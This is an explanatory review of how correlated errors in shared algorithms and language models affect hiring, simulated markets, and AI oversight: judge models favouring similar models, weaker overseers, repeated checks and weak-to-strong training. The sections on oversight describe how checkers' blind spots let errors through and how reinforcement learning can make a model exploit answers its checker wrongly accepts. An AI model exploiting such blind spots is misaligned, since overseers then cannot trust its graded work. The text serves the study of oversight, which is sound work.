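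In the model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Each firm's own ranking is correct half the time and random otherwise. A shared algorithm's ranking is correct slightly more often, 53% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
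|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.271 | 1.262 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.295 | 1.265 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then averages 1.265, less than the 1.271 each would average if both kept their own rankings. The loss comes from the second hire. If the shared ranking wrongly puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, but a separate ranking gives the second firm another chance to notice them.

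In this example the loss is only about 0.5%, and it disappears once the algorithm is right more than 54% of the time. The theorem shows only that a shared algorithm can cause harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the losses are modest whenever firms can rationally choose whether to adopt the common technology. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there doesn't seem grave.

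### Who gets rejected everywhere

Applicants may care less about average hiring quality than about being rejected by every firm for the same reason. Kim and colleagues simulated this risk with their 20 models' ratings of résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms had chosen at random, 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter and excluded the other 75%.

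This exclusion rate doesn't show how many rejections were mistakes. Twenty firms that all judged applicants perfectly would agree on the top quarter and also exclude 75%. Firms with a fixed number of jobs to fill would also have to consider lower-ranked applicants once their favourites had accepted other offers.

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, take this into account and find that applicants gain on average from a shared algorithm. The number of jobs is fixed in their model, so the same number of applicants find work either way. With a shared algorithm, an applicant who scores well at one firm scores well at all of them and can choose their favourite. With independent evaluations, the applicant might impress only one firm and have to settle for it. Peng and Garg also both worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

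The employers do worse in this model. When many firms evaluate applicants independently, a strong applicant whom some firms underrate will probably impress another, so almost all the strongest applicants find jobs. If the firms share an algorithm that underrates such an applicant, none of them hires that person. Strong applicants may therefore prefer independent evaluations, even though the average applicant who finds a job gets a better match under the shared algorithm.

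Kim and colleagues tested these predictions with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. Applicants who found jobs got the ones they liked best when all firms used the same model. In that market, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. But firms hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different company. These models were more correlated than a random selection, but their greater accuracy mattered more here.

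*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real decisions on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the screening company pymetrics. Applicants played short online games, and algorithms trained on current employees' results either recommended them or did not. Forty-two of the algorithms screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company was automatically rejected by any other that used the same algorithm. The algorithms turned down 41.8% of applications on average.

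Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4% for all ten. If every application had carried an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large US firms, by contrast, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was very close to what independent decisions would produce.

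The pymetrics algorithms were not language models. Shared or similar algorithms were also only one source of the correlation. The company reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against them at several employers. Some applicants may also have been less suited to all the jobs they applied for. But when the researchers ran all the algorithms on all the applicants, every applicant received at least one recommendation.

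### Trading agents that share information

Shared mistakes can build on each other in a financial market because each trade moves the price that other traders see, whereas in hiring, one firm's mistake doesn't change how good the next applicant is. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models as traders.

Researchers gave seven models 64 market scenarios and measured how each model's trades responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The behaviour that this response didn't explain was more strongly correlated between pairs of more capable models, whether or not the models came from the same company. Even with unlimited models, the variance of their average would have stayed at about half that of a single model, which is about what averaging two independent traders would achieve.

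This is a further but limited sign that models converge as they become more capable. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent observations. The correlated behaviour also wasn't necessarily wrong. The scenarios varied in recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, and good traders might react to these in similar ways.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the models received accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of the market grew. Their similarity did no harm because they pushed the price toward the true value.

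The result reversed when every model also read eight comments claiming that the value signal was 25–30% too high. Pricing errors then grew as more models took part. With only language models trading, the average error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

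Each simulated market contained copies of only one language model, and all the copies read the same false comments. The experiment therefore shows how badly identical traders can fail on shared misinformation, but it doesn't test whether a mixture of models from different companies would have resisted it.

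## Oversight by weaker or similar models

In AI oversight, one model checks, grades or trains another. The overseer is sometimes the weaker of the two, since the strongest model has no stronger one to check it. An overseer's value depends on how often it is right where the other model is wrong, which its overall accuracy doesn't measure.

### What an overseer can catch

Suppose a strong model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 50 wrong, while its overseer gets 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, the overseer will be right on about 40 of the strong model's 50 mistakes. If the overseer gets the same 50 questions wrong, it catches none of them. Even then, κ is only 0.35, because the difference in accuracy limits how high it can go. A developer who took 0.35 as a sign that the models were mostly independent would overestimate how many mistakes the overseer catches.

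Gorbett and colleagues give general limits on how often two models are both wrong. This rate can't exceed the better model's error rate, which is 5% here. It falls below the product of the two error rates, here 5% × 20% = 1%, only if the models' errors are negatively correlated.

Even an independent overseer raises many false alarms. In this example, it is wrong on 190 of the 950 questions that the strong model gets right. The two models disagree on 230 questions, and the strong model is wrong on only 40 of those. Adopting the overseer's answer whenever the two disagree would lower accuracy from 95% to 80%. A disagreement is a reason to look further, but deciding which model is right takes other evidence.

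Gorbett and colleagues compared reading models' verdicts from their internal activations with using their written answers. With the rate of accepted claims held equal, pairs of models both accepted 9.1% of false claims according to their activations and 13.3% in writing. The errors were no less correlated (0.28 for activations, 0.25 for written answers), so the improvement came from better accuracy rather than greater independence. Both models judged a fixed list of claims, and their errors might correlate more if one judged text that the other had written.

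### Judges without an answer key

Judge models often grade answers without access to the correct ones. Kim and colleagues simulated this on the HELM leaderboard by taking each company's most accurate model as a judge and using its answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated stronger ones.

Two kinds of grading error produce this pattern. The judge accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake, and it rejects a correct answer when it can't answer the question correctly. The table shows invented examples for a judge that gets 800 of 1,000 questions right.

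| Model graded | True score | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 600 | 20 | 120 | 700 |
| Stronger model | 900 | 120 | 60 | 840 |
| Perfect model | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 800 |
| Copy of the judge | 800 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |

The true gap between the weaker and the stronger model is 30 percentage points, but the judge's scores show a gap of only 14. The judge also ranks a copy of itself above the perfect model. It gives higher scores to models that share more of its mistakes.

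A real judge reads an answer before grading it, so it may recognise a right answer that it couldn't have found. Goel and colleagues tested this more realistic case by having nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The judges marked each answer right or wrong from their own knowledge. The researchers measured similarity separately, by calculating κp from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84.

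Some of that correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble capable judges and also deserve higher scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, so similarity accounts for 12–42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. The effect was generally weaker for larger judges. But even Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest, rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B as 67% correct. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

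Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to favour candidates like themselves. Shared mistakes alone would raise the scores of similar models, even if the judge had no preference for them. Familiar style or reasoning could add to the effect, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The control for accuracy is also imperfect, because it uses multiple-choice results while the judges graded free text. All nine judges date from 2024, so the result doesn't show how strong the effect is in current models.

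### Which wrong answers judges accept

Kuai and colleagues tested newer models, with GPT-5 among their three judges. They measured over-endorsement by precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. If 90% of all the answers a judge accepts are right, but only 80% of those it accepts from one model are, the judge over-endorses that model by ten points.

When judges graded answers to law and business questions, they over-endorsed the models they were more dependent on. Dependence was estimated beforehand on biology and psychology questions, using the two difficulty-adjusted tests. Its rank correlation with over-endorsement was 0.51 when measured by excess joint failures and 0.52 when measured by shared wrong options. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems without answer options, the figures were 0.44 and 0.46. An ordinary correlation between the models' errors barely predicted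 over-endorsement on the law and business questions (0.06).

Differences in model accuracy could explain part of this link. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. If a model is right 80% of the time, 92% of its accepted answers will be right, but if it is right only half the time, that share falls to 75%. The judge would therefore appear to over-endorse the weaker model, even though it treats both alike. Weaker models also have more room for excess joint failures, so accuracy could raise the correlation between the two measures.

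The mathematics result for joint failures also depends on how much extra weight the test gives to easy questions. The correlation was 0.44 with the weighting Kuai and colleagues chose, 0.03 without any weighting, and at most 0.28 with heavier weighting.

If dependent judges accept more errors, giving them less weight should improve a panel. Kuai and colleagues gave each judge a weight that rises with its accuracy and falls with its dependence on the other judges and on the model it is grading. They set the weights on 500 questions and tested them on another 500.

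| Method | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Weights from accuracy alone | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Weights from accuracy and dependence | 88.2% | 89.6% |

Nearly all the gain came from knowing which judges were accurate. With three judges and a cut-off at half the total weight, a weighted vote can differ from a simple majority only if one judge outweighs the other two combined. The panel then follows that judge. A larger panel would give a fairer test of whether measuring dependence helps.

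### When repeated checks agree

Users without an answer key sometimes ask a model the same question in several forms and trust the answer if it stays the same. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested this method on GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took 200 questions from each of four finance question sets and changed them in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, translating the question or adding irrelevant text.

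The models gave 2,014 wrong answers in 23,170 tests. About 60% of those wrong answers were highly consistent, and in 78% of these consistent cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Tan and colleagues found the same kind of error in older models. Consistent answers were still more likely to be right. The counts imply that 5.8% of them were wrong, compared with 34% of the inconsistent ones. But a user who checked only the inconsistent answers would miss most of the errors.

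Asking the other company's model would have helped less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. On the 4,264 tests that both models took, independent errors would have made both wrong about 45 times. Both were wrong 282 times, and on 159 of those both were also highly consistent. Hard questions probably explain some of the excess. Despite the paper's title, the models were answering questions rather than judging other models' answers. The result shows that two current models share stable errors, but a judge might still notice such an error in another model's answer.

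Repeating a check has the same weakness as repeating a question. Suppose a tenth of errors fall in a checker's blind spot, so it always accepts them, and it accepts each of the others with a 30% chance. A single check lets through 37% of the errors. If repeated checks were independent, five of them would let through only 0.37⁵, or 0.7%. They actually let through 10.2%, because the checker accepts the errors in its blind spot every time.

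*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives such ceilings and proposes estimating them by collecting errors from the model that needs checking and having the checker grade each one several times. The errors must come from that model because the checker may have different blind spots for another model's errors. The paper recommends a checker from another model family, or one that uses a different kind of input or evidence.

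### Training a strong model on weak labels

An overseer can also supply the labels for training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a way to study this at OpenAI, as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and have it label new examples.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
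3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to show what it could achieve.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor has 70% accuracy, the student 76% and the copy 82%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students usually beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest models from the GPT-4 family often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Students typically recovered about 10% when predicting which chatbot response people would prefer. Adding a training term that rewarded students for confidence in their own predictions raised recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when student and supervisor differed most in size,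 but no method worked well on every task.

A student model can beat its supervisor because it doesn't have to learn the supervisor's rule. Suppose the supervisor detects cows by looking for grass, so it mislabels cows on beaches. A student that also looks for grass can match all of the supervisor's labels, but it will repeat those mistakes. If the student already recognises cows, it can match most of the labels by looking for the animal instead, and so beat the supervisor.

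With unlimited training data, a student that simply fits the labels would copy the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the supervisor. The student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Still, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did.

Burns and colleagues also describe two ways the real problem may be harder than their experiment. Future models may have learned human mistakes well enough to imitate them easily. The training data for the models in the experiment also included human solutions to similar tasks, but no human solutions will exist for tasks beyond human ability.

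### Does it help if the supervisor makes different mistakes?

In the experiment where students copied small models' mistakes, Goel and colleagues also found that students gained more from supervisors that were less similar to them. The experiment used 12 pairs, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Before training, the researchers measured each student's similarity to its supervisor using κp, which had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's gain.

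Controlling for the gap in accuracy between supervisor and student removed most of this relationship, reducing the correlation to −0.35. A student that hasn't yet learned a task will give answers unlike its supervisor's, and it also has the most room to improve. The remaining correlation was statistically significant, but similarity explained only about 12% of the variation in gains that the accuracy gap didn't explain.

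The standard explanation for these gains is elicitation: the supervisor's labels prompt the student to use knowledge it already has. Goel and colleagues suggest that students also pick up complementary knowledge, things that the supervisor knows and they don't. To separate the two, they trained a comparison copy of each student on correct labels and divided the test questions into four groups. Their average accuracies imply these shares:

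| | Comparison copy right | Comparison copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 76.3% | 2.9% |
| Supervisor wrong | 10.0% | 10.8% |

On questions that the comparison copy got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to elicitation, since the student can't have learned them from the supervisor's knowledge. On questions that the supervisor got right and the comparison copy got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to complementary knowledge.

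Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives about 7.2 percentage points of the student's accuracy from elicited knowledge and about 1.2 from complementary knowledge. The 1.2 is probably too high, because the questions had two possible answers and an unsure student would sometimes guess correctly where its comparison copy was wrong.

Goel and colleagues also argue that weak-to-strong training has a higher ceiling than researchers had thought. The comparison copies averaged 86.3% accuracy, but at least one of the copy and the supervisor was right on 89.2% of the questions. The students reached 82.5%. To reach 89.2%, a student would have to give the correct model's answer whenever the two disagreed, and the labels don't identify which model is correct.

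*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model can outperform its weak teacher by at least the amount they disagree after training. Without those assumptions, disagreement alone doesn't show that the strong model has improved, because it could be the one that is wrong.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) studied cases where the strong model was confidently wrong in its supervisor's blind spots. It compared four training pipelines on two datasets about helpful and safe chatbot responses. Dependence between the two models was somewhat informative about these failures, but less so than the variation in the strong model's own predictions. Measuring shared errors alone would therefore be a poor way to predict these failures.

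### Newer tests of weak supervision

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave the problem to AI agents. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which chatbot responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working in parallel for five days found a method that recovered 97%.

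This is much higher than the roughly 10% that Burns and colleagues typically achieved on a similar task, though they used different models and data. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another method the researchers tried worked only on mathematics. When they applied one of the agents' leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems, the gain was only half a point, which could be chance.

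The agents also had help that a real overseer of superhuman models would lack. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions any number of times and receive a score based on those labels. The correct labels therefore influenced which method the agents chose, even though the student trained without them.

Without assigned starting points, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the student train on its own predictions. When Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different research direction, the agents kept exploring more varied ideas and recovered more of the gap.

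Training can also make an overseer's blind spots more harmful. If a model finds a kind of wrong answer that its checker accepts, reinforcement learning will make that kind of answer more common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on their frequency than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. Random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable ones can halt or reverse it.

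According to the survey, the checker's errors also change as the model improves. A developer who measures the overlap before training could therefore underestimate the overlap afterwards. The survey recommends testing the checker on the model's current answers.

### Easier checks and outside evidence

An overseer can sometimes check an answer without solving the problem itself. To check a completed Sudoku, it only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit once, which is much easier than finding the solution. Two models that fail to solve the same puzzles may therefore still catch each other's mistakes.

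*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this holds, using 37 open-weight models and nine benchmarks. It measured verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision (the share of the answers it accepts that are right) minus the solver's accuracy. If a solver is right half the time, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a precision of 75%, so its gain is 25 points. If it accepted 60% of wrong answers, its gain would be 10 points.

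Checking helped most on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles. It helped less on factual questions, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver. Most of the evidence that language models share errors comes from multiple-choice tests with many factual questions, so it may overstate the problem for tasks whose answers are easy to check.

Models checking answers accepted more wrong ones from models whose solutions resembled their own, and checking helped least when models checked their own work. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Lu and colleagues found that reasoning training strengthened both tendencies.

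This finding counts against the idea that models must get worse at overseeing each other as they become more capable. A checker's growing ability to spot mistakes can outweigh its growing similarity to the solver. But the comparison treats Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading models.

A checker from a different family may not need to be stronger than the solver. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a checker's disagreement detected errors on MMLU about equally well whether or not the checker was the more capable model, and the best pairs were models of the same size from different families. Stronger checkers did better on TriviaQA, where models answer trivia questions without options and a checker trained differently from the solver may still not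 know the answer.

Almost all this evidence on similarity is correlational. Similar models usually also share a developer, training data or a writing style, and any of these could affect how one grades the other. A more convincing test would be to make a judge less similar to the model it grades without changing the judge's accuracy, but how to do this remains an open problem.

Outside evidence can make oversight depend less on what the overseer knows. A program can run code, and a reference answer can show a judge that its own answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Krumdick and colleagues of 1,200 responses to business and finance questions. Without reference answers, judges agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves.

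In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model configurations wrote and graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. When judges had the official answers and marking criteria, the more capable ones graded no better than the less capable ones. Without the answers and criteria, grading became unreliable, scores rose, and the amount of effort a judge put in affected the grading. The test is small, and official answers exist only for questions that someone has already solved.

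When correct answers are expensive to obtain, a developer can check a random sample of outputs against them, but this finds shared errors slowly. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated a system whose cheap checker missed 76% of errors, which left a long-run error rate of 25%. Checking a random 40% of items against the correct answers lowered this rate only to 22%, because the cheap checker already handled most of those items well. Using four checkers that missed errors independently of each other, and rejecting an answer if any of them flagged it, lowered the rate to 14%. This required four model calls per question, and real checkers that miss some of the same errors would achieve less.
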